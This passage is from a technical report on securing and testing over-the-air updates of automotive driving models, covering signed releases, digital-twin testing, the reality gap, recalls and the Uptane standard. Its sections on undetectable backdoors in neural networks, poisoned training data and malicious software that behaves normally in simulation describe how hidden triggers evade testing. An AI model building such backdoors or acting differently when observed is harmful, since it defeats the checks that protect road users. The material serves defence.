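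Anyone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign any file until the cars stop trusting that key. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce this risk, but an attacker who takes over the account or build service behind them can still obtain valid ones. The public log would then contain a signature the maker never intended, but someone has to monitor the log to notice it. Requiring a separate signature from the build platform adds protection, because a thief with only the release key could not produce a matching build record.

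Suppliers may deliver a compiled model without its weights, source code or training data. The carmaker can test and sign this binary but cannot rebuild it, so its signature shows only that it received and approved that file. NVIDIA compares loading a compiled model, which it calls an engine, from an untrusted source to running untrusted native code, and advises against using third-party engines at all. A carmaker could ask for the weights and compile them itself, or have an independent laboratory repeat the build under a confidentiality agreement. Liu and Tsai suggest that a trusted execution environment could perform the build and sign a statement of its inputs and outputs. The carmaker would then rely on the hardware instead of the supplier's word, but the statement would not show that the training data were sound.

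### How far carmakers use these tools

Carmakers publish very little about how they record a driving model's origin and sign its release. Most of the evidence concerns software bills of materials (SBOMs), and much of it comes from other industries.

*SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers 334 organisations, few of them carmakers or their suppliers. About 78% had begun to use SBOMs, but only 9% had reached a mature, automated stage. When they bought ready-made software, 39% never received an SBOM and another 39% rarely did. Only 10% required SBOMs in supplier contracts. The survey gives no separate figures for carmakers, but if they are similar, many have better SBOMs for their own code than for the software they buy.

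Auto-ISAC (2025), the car industry's group for sharing information about cyber threats, published SBOM guidance that 54 carmakers and suppliers helped develop. It described SBOMs as in the early stages of adoption worldwide. The guidance shows interest across the industry but does not measure how widely SBOMs are used.

DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) reports that the US rule on Chinese and Russian software in connected cars has applied to automated driving software since 17 March 2026. The text of the rule, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), requires manufacturers that must file a declaration to keep records of the author, time, component and supplier of proprietary additions. They can do this with a software bill of materials (SBOM), but the rule allows records to be kept "either through an SBOM or otherwise". According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final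 Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*, the government also dropped a proposed duty to submit an SBOM with the declaration, so a carmaker can comply without using SBOMs.

There is even less evidence on model signing and build provenance. NVIDIA signs the models in its general online catalogue with OMS, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that recipients still have to set up the signature checks by hand. Weiß and colleagues' pipeline delivered two versions of an object detector to small laboratory robots and checked files after installation, but they describe no signatures, build provenance or bill of materials. Carmakers may well have stronger systems in-house, but outsiders currently cannot tell.

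## Testing an update on a digital twin before release

A valid signature shows who approved a release. To decide whether to approve it, the maker can first install it on a digital twin. Agrawal and colleagues propose a framework for this in *Digital Twin Based Attestation for OTA Updates* (2025). In their title, "attestation" means checking on the twin that an update is compatible with the vehicle and works properly, rather than obtaining cryptographic evidence from a device. Passing this check therefore doesn't show what software is installed on any real car.

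### Building a virtual copy of the right car

The maker begins the test by fetching data from the twin that records the car's software: the hardware variant, the list of ECUs, the software version on each and the calibration data. The car's existing configuration matters because a release may work on a fully updated car and fail on one that missed the last two updates.

A large fleet contains more vehicle variants than a maker can keep on site. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) expect makers to keep the common variants for physical tests and to test the others virtually, on digital twins that are precise enough.

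Engineers then assemble virtual ECUs to match the record. *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins* (Dingler and Boenke, 2026) describes a virtual ECU as a software replica that runs the same compiled program as the real computer. It imitates the processor, memory layout, network connections and peripherals, such as timers. A carmaker can therefore test a supplier's program without its source code. In *AUTOSAR-Compatible Level-4 Virtual ECU for the Verification of the Target Binary*, Kim, Kwak and Cho (2024) built a virtual ECU for programs based on AUTOSAR, a software standard that many carmakers share, and tested the programs without any physical ECU.

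Virtual ECUs trade speed against accurate timing. The emulator QEMU translates blocks of the ECU's program into instructions for the host computer, which is fast but only roughly estimates how long the real chip would take. SystemC, a modelling language with its own simulated clock, controls timing better but runs more slowly. Many virtual ECUs combine QEMU and SystemC.

If one virtual ECU runs ahead of the others, its messages arrive too early and the test becomes unrealistic. *A Coordination Layer for Time Synchronization in Level-4 Multi-vECU Simulation* (2025) presents software that synchronizes virtual ECUs. The software also reproduces the CAN bus's rule for which of two simultaneous messages goes first. Running parts of the simulation in parallel cut the simulation time by up to 85.2% with eight virtual ECUs.

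The computer that runs the driving model is the hardest to copy. Dingler and Boenke had AI coding models write a virtual processor. They ran short test programs on it and on a trusted simulator, compared the results after each instruction, and fed the differences back to the AI until the virtual processor handled the full ARMv8 instruction set. But they left graphics processors and other accelerators, which usually run driving models, to future work. Compiled models often run only on the type of chip they were built for, so the maker usually has to put the real driving computer on a bench and connect it to a simulated car.

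### Installing the candidate and driving with it

Installation can fail even if the new software is faultless. Khare's *Development of HIL Based Methodology for Over-The-Air Updates Validation* describes a real-hardware test bench where engineers can rewrite an ECU's firmware, change its settings, run the security checks and force a rollback to the old version. They can also inject faults, such as a power cut halfway through an update, without risking a car.

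Once the candidate is in place, compatibility tests check that it fits into memory, can read the car's map and calibration files, and exchanges messages that the other ECUs can interpret. Timing tests measure the delay across the whole chain from sensor to brake. Suppose the hypothetical pedestrian detector receives an image every 33 milliseconds. If the old version needs 25 milliseconds per image and the new one needs 40, the new version will fall behind and have to skip images, however accurate it is.

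Driving tests put the virtual car into traffic. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) presents scenario-based testing as a structured alternative to broad or random testing, and describes twins as especially useful for rare or dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian suddenly crossing or poor visibility. Before testing, the maker has to define what counts as a pass in each scenario, for example that the car stops at least a metre short of the pedestrian.

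Replaying recorded camera images is often enough to test a detector, because the detector's output cannot change what the camera recorded. A new planner may brake earlier than the car in the recording did, which would change what happens next, so testing it requires a simulator in which other road users react.

*From Code to Road* (2026) describes testing the software in three stages, each closer to the real car. Engineers first run it on the same computer as the simulated surroundings, then on separate hardware, and finally on the central computer of a car on a test bench, while another computer simulates the traffic. Differences in timing, communication and execution may appear at the second stage, and engineers can correct them before they use the car.

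### A twin for security checks

A driving test is unlikely to reveal that an ECU contains an outdated library with a known security flaw. *Using a Cyber Digital Twin for Continuous Automotive Security Requirements Verification* (Franco da Silva, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find such flaws with a twin that records an ECU's firmware rather than simulating driving. The software unpacks the compiled firmware and lists its libraries, network interfaces, operating system settings, passwords and encryption keys. It then checks the libraries against public vulnerability databases and discards any vulnerabilities that do not apply to this configuration. It also searches the compiled code for unreported weaknesses. If a library has a known flaw, the system can run the firmware in isolation and try to trigger the flaw.

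The software then links each finding to a security requirement, using a table that experts compiled by hand. For instance, one version of the SQLite database library may read memory after releasing it, so firmware that contains this version fails a requirement for hardened software. If no finding relates to a requirement, the software counts the requirement as met, even though the tool may have missed something.

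Franco da Silva and colleagues analysed about 100 automotive firmwares. Those with a full operating system had on average about 600 known vulnerabilities, around 20 of them critical. The search for unreported weaknesses found about 80 per firmware. These figures date from 2020, and the article does not include the number of false alarms or exploitable findings. Two of its four authors worked for Cybellum, the company behind the tool. One advantage of the method is that the maker can repeat the analysis without access to a car whenever someone publishes a new flaw, and each analysis takes between a few minutes and a few hours.

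### Why the same weights can give different numbers

The twin and the car may run the same weights on the same image and still produce slightly different outputs. Because of rounding, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and different chips add in different orders. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) squared 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, and added the squares, which should give exactly 1. An NVIDIA A100 processor returned 0.99999994, and an NVIDIA H100 returned 0.99999905.

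A digital twin's results can differ from a car's even when both use the same type of chip. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites research in which language models gave different answers when the number of inputs processed together or the number of processors changed. A twin that processes images in batches of 32 to save time may therefore not exactly reproduce the results of a car that processes them one at a time.

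Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on the same chip with two kinds of software for the network's calculations. With four-byte weights, the outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, although the predicted label never changed. When they converted the network to one-byte integers, the outputs were bit-for-bit identical with both kinds of software and on three types of ARM processor. Two larger networks also gave identical results on two types of ARM processor, for 500 images each.

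Integers behave differently because a computer can add them without rounding, so the order does not matter as long as the total fits into the space reserved for it. Order can matter on some x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, because they have an instruction that adds two products and caps the sum at 32,767. For 200 × 90 + 210 × 90, it returns 32,767 instead of 36,900. Different programs pair the products differently, so the cap affects different sums and the programs can get different totals.

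The invented detector has one-byte weights, so its maker might be able to require identical outputs from the twin and the car. This is possible only if the values passed between the network's layers are also integers, which one-byte weights do not guarantee. The maker would also have to confirm the result on its own chips, because Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested ordinary ARM processors, not specialised accelerators for cars.

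They also found that converting the two larger networks to integers changed the predicted label on 8.0% and 6.8% of the images. The twin therefore has to run the converted network.

### Setting a tolerance

If the outputs cannot match exactly, the maker needs a tolerance, a limit on how far they may differ. To set it, the maker can run an already approved release on both the twin and several real driving computers, using the same recorded images, and measure the differences. The tolerance should be slightly above the largest of these harmless differences and well below any difference that would change what the car does. If no such value exists, the outputs are too unstable for this kind of comparison.

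A common rule treats the car's value a and the twin's value b as matching if |a − b| ≤ A + R × |b|. R is the permitted difference as a share of the twin's value, and A is a small fixed allowance that lets the rule work when that value is near zero.

Small differences matter most near a decision threshold. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence reaches 0.5, and the maker accepts differences of up to 0.001 between the twin and the car. Confidences of 0.7312 on the twin and 0.7309 in the car lead to the same decision. Confidences of 0.5001 and 0.4999 are even closer, but the twin reports a pedestrian and the car does not. The maker therefore has to compare the final decisions as well as the confidences, and look separately at scenes near the threshold.

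*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding differences are also large enough to invalidate many of the mathematical safety proofs that existing tools produce for neural networks. Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker who alters a model before release can make its prediction for a chosen input depend on the type of chip it runs on.

A tolerance is suitable only for comparing outputs. The files themselves must still have exactly the expected hash.

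### Comparing the new version with the old

The new detector should give different outputs from the old one, since otherwise there would be no reason to release it. The maker needs to know whether the changes are improvements. In a paired test, both versions process the same scenes. In this invented case there are 10,000 replayed scenes:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
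| **Old version correct** | 9,790 | 10 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 170 |

In 9,960 scenes both versions were right or both were wrong, so these scenes do not favour either. In the other 40, only the new version was right in 30 and only the old version was right in 10. If the versions were equally good, each of these 40 scenes would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.2%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The new version makes 20 fewer errors per 10,000 scenes, or 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.32.

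Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The old version failed in 200 scenes and the new one in 180. If the maker had tested each version on a different set of 10,000 scenes, two equally good versions would show a gap this large by chance about 30% of the time.

The calculation treats the 40 scenes as independent. If 20 of the 30 improvements are consecutive images of one person at one crossing, they count as little more than one improvement. An average can also hide a dangerous change. Engineers should look at all ten scenes that got worse, and if most of them show wheelchair users at night, the maker should refuse the release despite the better total. It is best to write down such grounds for refusal before the test, so that nobody is tempted to fit them to the result.

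### What a run without failures is worth

A candidate that passes all n independent test runs could still have a failure rate p above zero. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. Zero failures in n runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the candidate fails in at most about one run in 3,300. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require three million runs without a failure. A single failure in n runs raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

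The runs must be independent and represent the situations the maker's claim covers. Repeating a simulation a thousand times with the same settings adds no evidence if the result never changes. If engineers correct a failure and repeat the scenarios that exposed it, the new passes show that the correction worked, but they are not evidence about other situations. The limit applies only to the twin, and the rate on the road may be higher if the twin is inaccurate.

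### Letting the car simulate the update

Malicious code can stay inactive throughout the maker's tests and activate only on a particular date or after a particular event. *(Do Not) Trust in Ecosystems* (Cioroaica, Kuhn and Buhnova, 2019) proposes that the car itself should evaluate new software while driving. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) applies this idea to updates that an insider may have sabotaged. The car should gradually build trust in an update before letting it control critical driving functions.

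Cioroaica, Di Giandomenico and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Monitoring for malicious behaviors detection in Smart Ecosystems*, describe how a car could test an update on a digital twin before letting it take control. The car downloads the update together with its twin, which here is a simplified, executable description of how the update should behave. The car feeds the twin current sensor data and simulates the next moments faster than they happen. If the twin does something dangerous, the car keeps the update from taking control and switches to a predefined safe behaviour. If the twin behaves well, the update may run, but a monitor compares its decisions with the twin's. If a decision deviates or arrives too late, the car also switches to the safe behaviour, which might mean stopping.

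The twin comes from the same source as the update, so an insider who hides a malicious function in the update could leave it out of the twin, and the simulation would not reveal it. The monitor might still detect the update behaving differently from its twin, but by then the car would have only a moment to react.

Malicious software might also detect that it is in a simulation and run normally until the simulation ends. Cioroaica and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the twin to something like a table that lists the permitted range of outputs for each combination of inputs. This could work for a speed controller with a few inputs, but no table could cover all the images that a pedestrian detector might receive.

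Buhnova warns that the monitor may also report harmless software because it deviates slightly from an imprecise twin, and an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous in itself. *Predictive Simulation for Building Trust Within Service-Based Ecosystems*, by Cioroaica, Daoudagh and Marchetti, extends the idea to online services and adds that communication delays are a considerable obstacle, so the simulation has to run in the car whenever response time is critical. The two papers that followed the 2019 proposal describe designs and report no trials in a car, so for now the idea cannot replace tests before release.

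### Tying the verdict to the release

A test result justifies releasing only the file that was in the test. The maker therefore has to record the result in a form that names this file and that nobody can alter unnoticed. The in-toto project provides ready-made formats for common kinds of signed statement, including one for test results. For the first hardware variant of the invented detector, the statement could look like this:

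| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the compiled file for the first variant |
| Result | Passed |
| Configuration | Names and hashes of the virtual ECUs, simulator, scenarios and calibration data that make up the twin |
| Link | Address of the full test report |
| Tests | Names of the tests that passed, gave a warning or failed |

The test system calculates the hash from the file it has just run and signs the statement with a key that the developers and the update server cannot use. The second variant needs its own test and statement.

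SLSA defines a shorter record, a verification summary. It contains the artefact's hash, the verifier's name, the time of verification, the policy applied, the evidence considered and a verdict of "PASSED" or "FAILED". The update server can then rely on one summary instead of interpreting hundreds of individual tests.

Before publishing the release, the server calculates the hash of each file and looks for a passing result with the same hash. It checks that the test system signed the result, that the policy is current and that the twin's configuration matches the cars due to receive the update. If any check fails, the server does not publish the release. Someone who swaps the detector after the test would also have to forge a new result.

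An intruder who controls the update server could switch this check off. The maker can guard against this by also requiring a passing result before anyone may use the release key, so that an untested file never receives a valid signature. The test system is still a target, because whoever controls it can sign a pass for a test that never ran.

A test result can also go out of date. If a garage fits a different type of camera, the configuration in the statement no longer describes that car. The server should then withhold the update until the maker has tested the new combination.

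## What a test on a digital twin can miss

An update can pass every test on a digital twin and still be dangerous on the road. The twin may differ from the car in a way that affects the result, the tests may leave out the situation in which the update fails, or someone may have tampered with the twin. In all three cases the car can hold exactly the file that passed, so attestation would not detect the problem.

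### Where the twin differs from the car

Researchers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can mislead. A simulator that is more forgiving than real roads gives false confidence, because failures that happen on the road never appear in the test. A simulator can also raise false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults the car does not have.

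Simulated sensors are a frequent reason that a test on a digital twin misses a fault. The simulator has to approximate how light reflects off wet asphalt, how a lens blurs the edges of an image and how much noise the camera adds. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. Newer methods reconstruct a virtual scene from recordings of a real one, but materials and reflections are still difficult to reproduce. A simulator may therefore be good enough for testing a planner, which works from a list of nearby objects, but not for testing a pedestrian detector, which works from the images.

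A test on a digital twin can also miss delays in the car's computer. A twin on a fast server may deliver a detection sooner than a hot or busy computer in the car would. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a delay missing from the simulation can use up a safety margin. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found 179 studies that try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and only two do so by imitating the timing of the computing hardware.

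The car also changes after the maker has built the twin. Tyres and brakes wear, grit scratches the camera lenses, and garages fit replacement parts. Suppose the twin is set to brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its braking distance from 50 km/h is v²/2a, or 12.1 metres. If worn tyres reduce the real car's braking to 6.5 metres per second squared, it needs 14.8 metres and would hit a pedestrian whom the virtual car stops a metre short of.

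### An experiment with a small car and its twin

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap with a small-scale car on indoor tracks and a digital twin of the car. They tested two driving systems. One was a single neural network, trained on nearly 180,000 images from the real car, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other used separate modules to locate obstacles with a depth sensor, plan a path around them and follow it.

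Both systems drove the real car and the simulated one. The team also tested two mixed setups, in which the real car moved around the track but received either purely simulated sensor data or real sensor data with virtual objects drawn in. A run failed if the car left its lane or hit an obstacle.

| System and track | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects in real sensor data |
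|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, same track | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 failed | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the bend, a tester relying on the simulation would have approved the system that failed half its real runs and rejected the one that failed none. The simulation underestimated the camera network's performance on the familiar track and overestimated it in the new room. On an easier track, with the obstacles on straight sections, neither system failed in any setting.

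To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the team bypassed its sensors and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The failures had come from perception, and the simulator had masked them because its sensor data were too clean.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same steering commands, its left-turn radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. On right turns the error was only 0.16 metres. The team suspects that the twin was calibrated on right turns.

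These samples are small. If the modular system had the same failure rate in both settings, chance would produce a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 about 8% of the time. For the camera network's split of 0 of 5 against 5 of 5, the probability is under 1%. A carmaker's simulator may well be better than one for a small indoor car. The experiment also did not test the effect of a slow onboard chip, because a workstation ran the driving software in every setting. But because the errors went both ways, a maker could not have corrected for them just by setting a stricter pass mark.

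The wider literature makes it hard to tell how often improvements to a simulator lead to correct verdicts. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues examined, only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A study can show that its simulated images look more like photographs without showing that a detector fails on the same images in simulation as in reality.

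### Situations that the tests leave out

Even a perfect twin shows only what happens in the scenarios engineers run. Suppose the invented pedestrian detector always overlooks people carrying large mirrors, and that such a person appears in one street scene in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 scenes has only about a 10% chance of including one. By the 3/n rule, a clean result on all 10,000 scenes could not rule out a flaw this rare.

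Some omissions are easier to foresee, such as poor light and bad weather. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* reports that driving systems built on vision-language models, which combine images with text, perform 20–30% worse in low light and 15–25% worse in heavy rain. A set of tests with only dry, sunny days would miss both drops.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) is a set of simulated tests for driving models in unfamiliar situations. Each unusual route has an ordinary counterpart at the same location with the same traffic, so engineers can attribute a worse result to the unusual element. However, the tests can include only unusual elements that somebody has thought of, and the team does not argue that its results transfer directly to the road.

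A backdoor makes a model fail in a situation the attacker chose, such as when someone wears a clothing pattern that makes the detector overlook them. The tests will omit that situation because the testers do not know the pattern, and there are far too many possible images to try them all.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are backdoors that no practical test can detect. They gave two kinds of construction, which rest on different assumptions.

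One type of backdoor works with any classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. The attacker creates a key pair for digital signatures and builds the signature check into the model, along with the public key. The model then treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. In an image, the signature could be hidden in the last bit of each pixel value, where nobody would see it. An ordinary image has no valid signature, so the model classifies it normally. The attacker can sign any image with the private key, and the model then gives the answer the attacker chose.

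A tester would have to forge a signature to find such an image. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so if it were false, the signatures that protect software updates would be insecure too.

This result applies to testers who only feed inputs to the model and look at its answers, as they do when testing on a digital twin. An expert who examined the weights might notice the signature check, because the construction does not disguise it.

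The other kind of construction withstands even an examination of all the weights and training data. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and don't change during training. The attacker replaces these weights with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input changes the model's answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two types of network. To detect the backdoor in one, a tester would have to solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. To detect the backdoor in the other, the tester would have to solve sparse PCA, which here means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. A weakness of both backdoors is that anyone who obtains an input both with and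 without the trigger can subtract one from the other to find the secret pattern and use it too.

### What the proof means for driving models

If a driving model comes from an untrusted source, good test results cannot rule out a backdoor. Tests may still catch ordinary faults and cruder backdoors.

The proof for inspected weights does not cover typical driving networks, which have many layers and adjust them all in training. Newer results come closer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers some deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose later layers meet certain conditions. The backdoor lets its creator find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to common image classifiers,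 including some for traffic signs, by altering the weights after training. A carmaker could detect this alteration by comparing hashes if it had trained the model itself, but not if it had bought the finished model.

The signature construction works in networks of any depth, but the attacker has to control the input precisely, which someone with access to the cable between camera and computer could do. A printed sign is less likely to work, because distance, lighting and camera noise would disturb the hidden bits. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make a trigger tolerate some disturbance. Further training can't be relied on to remove the backdoor, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that the usual training method no longer changes its weights.

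How well a backdoor can be hidden also depends on what the attacker controls. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot give the backdoor cryptographic protection. The model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

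However, the defender needs those examples first, and may get them only after an accident. The hypothetical detector could therefore be trained on mislabelled images and still pass its twin tests, though investigators might later work out the trigger. A supplier or employee who controls the weights, or the random numbers used in training, does not face this limit.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. The carmaker could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. It could also add different random noise to several copies of each image and average the detector's answers. This blocks triggers that are small compared with the noise, but too much noise makes the detector less accurate,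 and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

### Tampering with the twin

An attacker who can change the test does not have to hide anything in the update. Someone with access to the simulator could give the virtual road more grip, delete the scenarios that a release fails, or lower the pass mark. If the signed test result lists the hashes of the simulator and scenarios, the maker can detect such changes by comparing those hashes with an approved list.

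Data that are supposed to change are harder to protect than fixed data. A twin receives regular reports on its car's condition, and a compromised car could report that its worn brakes are healthy. The false value would reach the twin through the proper channel, and a changed hash would not reveal it, because genuine reports change the hash too.

*Threat Modeling and Attacks on Digital Twins of Vehicles* (2025) reviews 23 academic studies on the security of automotive twins, found in a search covering January 2015 to February 2024. (The abstract gives 23 studies out of 882 publications, but the description of the method gives 20 out of 854.) The review found that researchers often had not validated their threat models well. Most twins also addressed only part of what the UN's cybersecurity regulation for vehicles requires, with notable gaps in continuous threat monitoring, testing of secure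 software updates and supply chain modelling.

A carmaker that wants to approve updates on a twin needs all three. But the review excluded industrial tools, so carmakers may be further ahead than it suggests. It also mostly covers using twins to rehearse attacks on cars safely, and does not show how often anyone attacks the twins themselves.

A maker can check its own twin by keeping a few old releases with known defects and regularly running them on it. If one passes, the twin has changed. This check would not expose an attacker who interferes only with the test of one new release.

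### Recorded drives and cautious releases

Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend several stages between the simulator and the whole fleet. One is to replay recorded drives, which avoids artificial images, but the recordings contain only what earlier cars encountered. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that the inputs that cause failures in tests on recordings can also differ from those that cause failures when the system is driving.

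In shadow mode, the new model runs in real cars without controlling them, and engineers compare its decisions with those of the model that is driving. This tests the new model in real weather, with scratched lenses and on the car's own computer. However, if both models miss the same pedestrian, engineers see no disagreement to investigate. Shadow mode also doesn't test how the new model responds to the results of its own steering, and running two models at once may slow both down.

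A staged rollout first lets the new version control a small group of cars. If engineers find no unexpected braking or restarts, they extend the release to a whole city and then to others. If 100 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day for a week, they cover 35,000 kilometres, and a fault that occurs once per million kilometres has only about a 3% chance of appearing. With 10,000 cars the chance is 97%, but all 10,000 then have the fault.

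An automatic return to the old version works only for problems the car can detect. A blank screen is easy to detect, but when a detector misses a pedestrian, its output is the same as if no one were there. Replacing the driving software in traffic would also be dangerous, so Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest that the car switch to a more conservative controller. None of these measures would expose a backdoor unless someone happened to present the trigger.

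### Two updates that failed after release

On 13 November 2023 Rivian, a US maker of electric pickups and SUVs, released update 2023.42. InsideEVs reports that it left owners with blank infotainment screens. The windscreen defroster controls could also become unavailable, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Rivian cancelled the update within two hours, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it. The company released a corrected version two days later and had repaired every vehicle by 19 November.

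The recall report gives no cause. Wassim Bensaid, Rivian's head of software engineering, explained on Reddit that the company had mistakenly sent out "the wrong build with the wrong security certificates" instead of the build that had been through beta testing. Electrek quoted his post in *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*.

The Jeep failure in October 2025 was more dangerous. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. An over-the-air update could disrupt communication between the telematics unit and the computer that controls the hybrid drive. That computer could then restart while the car was moving, and the car could lose power without warning.

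By 14 October the manufacturer, FCA US, had received 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports that might concern the problem, all within five days. NHTSA called the same day to report more than 200 complaints. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries. It temporarily stopped the power losses by changing a policy on its servers, but its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, said the final remedy was not yet available. The field for the cause in the recall report is blank, so only the chain of events is public, without the underlying error.

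| Check | Could it have caught the Rivian fault? | Could it have caught the Jeep fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Twin test of the intended release | No, because Rivian sent out a different build | Possibly, if the twin included both computers and the company's servers |
| Comparing the hashes of the published and tested files | Yes | Only if FCA US had published a file it had not tested |
| Installing the published update on a car set up like a customer's | Yes | Possibly not, if restarts were rare |
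| Releasing to a small group first | Yes, with fewer cars affected | Probably, if the cars reported restarts |
| Automatic return to the old version | Yes, if the car checked that its screens worked | Only if the car connected the restart of one computer with the update of another |

Attestation would have exposed Rivian's mistake only if the reference value came from the build that had passed beta testing. If Rivian had calculated that value from the file it published, every affected vehicle would have matched. The temporary fix in the Jeep case suggests that the company's servers contributed to the failure. If so, the update might have passed a test on a twin that reproduced only the car, even if the twin was accurate.

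## Delivering the update without substitution or rollback

Once a release has passed its tests and the maker has signed it, the cars have to download and install it. A car that checks only the signature can still install the wrong software, because a genuine file may be out of date or incompatible with the rest of the car.

Suppose release 7 of a pedestrian detector often fails to detect people in wheelchairs, and release 8 corrects the fault. The signature on release 7 stays valid after release 8 is published. In a rollback attack, someone sends the old file to a car that already has the new one, which brings the fault back. In a freeze attack, someone who controls the car's connection keeps resending the maker's last message from before release 8, so the car finds nothing new to install. A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that do not work together, such as the new detector and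 a calibration file in the old format. An attacker who steals the signing key can make cars accept any file.

### How Uptane divides the work

Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, addresses all four attacks. US researchers developed it with the car industry, and many in the industry treat it as the de facto standard, according to *Towards a formal verification of secure vehicle software updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026). Uptane's guiding principle is that an attacker should have to compromise at least two parts of the update system to breach it.

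The maker signs metadata, small files that describe the software. Uptane divides this task among four roles, each with its own keys. Some roles need several signatures, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge their metadata. The table gives the numbers that Uptane's developers suggest for the store of software files.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
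| Root | The list of public keys for all four roles | Continued use of a stolen key | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and hashes of each software file | Altered files | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of all Targets metadata | Mixtures of old and new metadata | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest Snapshot metadata | Unnoticed withholding of updates | 1 of 2 |

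All metadata have a version number and an expiry date. A car rejects metadata older than those it last accepted. It also rejects expired metadata, which limits a freeze attack. The metadata a car uses to check for new updates should expire after about a day.

The car therefore needs a reliable clock. An attacker who sets the clock back can prolong a freeze, and one who sets it far forward makes all metadata look expired, so the car can't update at all. Uptane's developers advise against taking the time from GPS, because attackers can fake civilian GPS signals. A correct clock lets the car detect a freeze from the expiry date, but the car still won't get release 8 while the attacker keeps blocking the connection.

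Two separate servers hold the metadata, and each has all four roles. The image repository stores the software files. People run it and sign its Root and Targets metadata with offline keys, which can't be reached through the server. The director repository chooses the software for each car. It has to answer cars at any hour, so an automated process signs its instructions with online keys. It also uses a database of every car's ECUs, their serial numbers and their keys.

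### The invented update on its way to a car

Release 8 of the hypothetical detector would pass through Uptane like this:

1. The maker uploads the compiled files for both hardware variants to the image repository. Three of the four key holders sign metadata that list each file's name, size, hash, hardware variant and release counter, here 8. The hashes have to be those of the files that passed the twin tests.
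2. One ECU in the car, the primary, handles downloads for the others. It sends the director repository a signed list of the software on each ECU.
3. The director repository checks this list against its database. It finds that the driving computer is the second variant and has release 7, checks which other files release 8 depends on, and signs an instruction for the ECU with that serial number.
4. The primary checks the time and then the director repository's Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets metadata. Because there is something new to install, it checks the same four kinds of metadata from the image repository.
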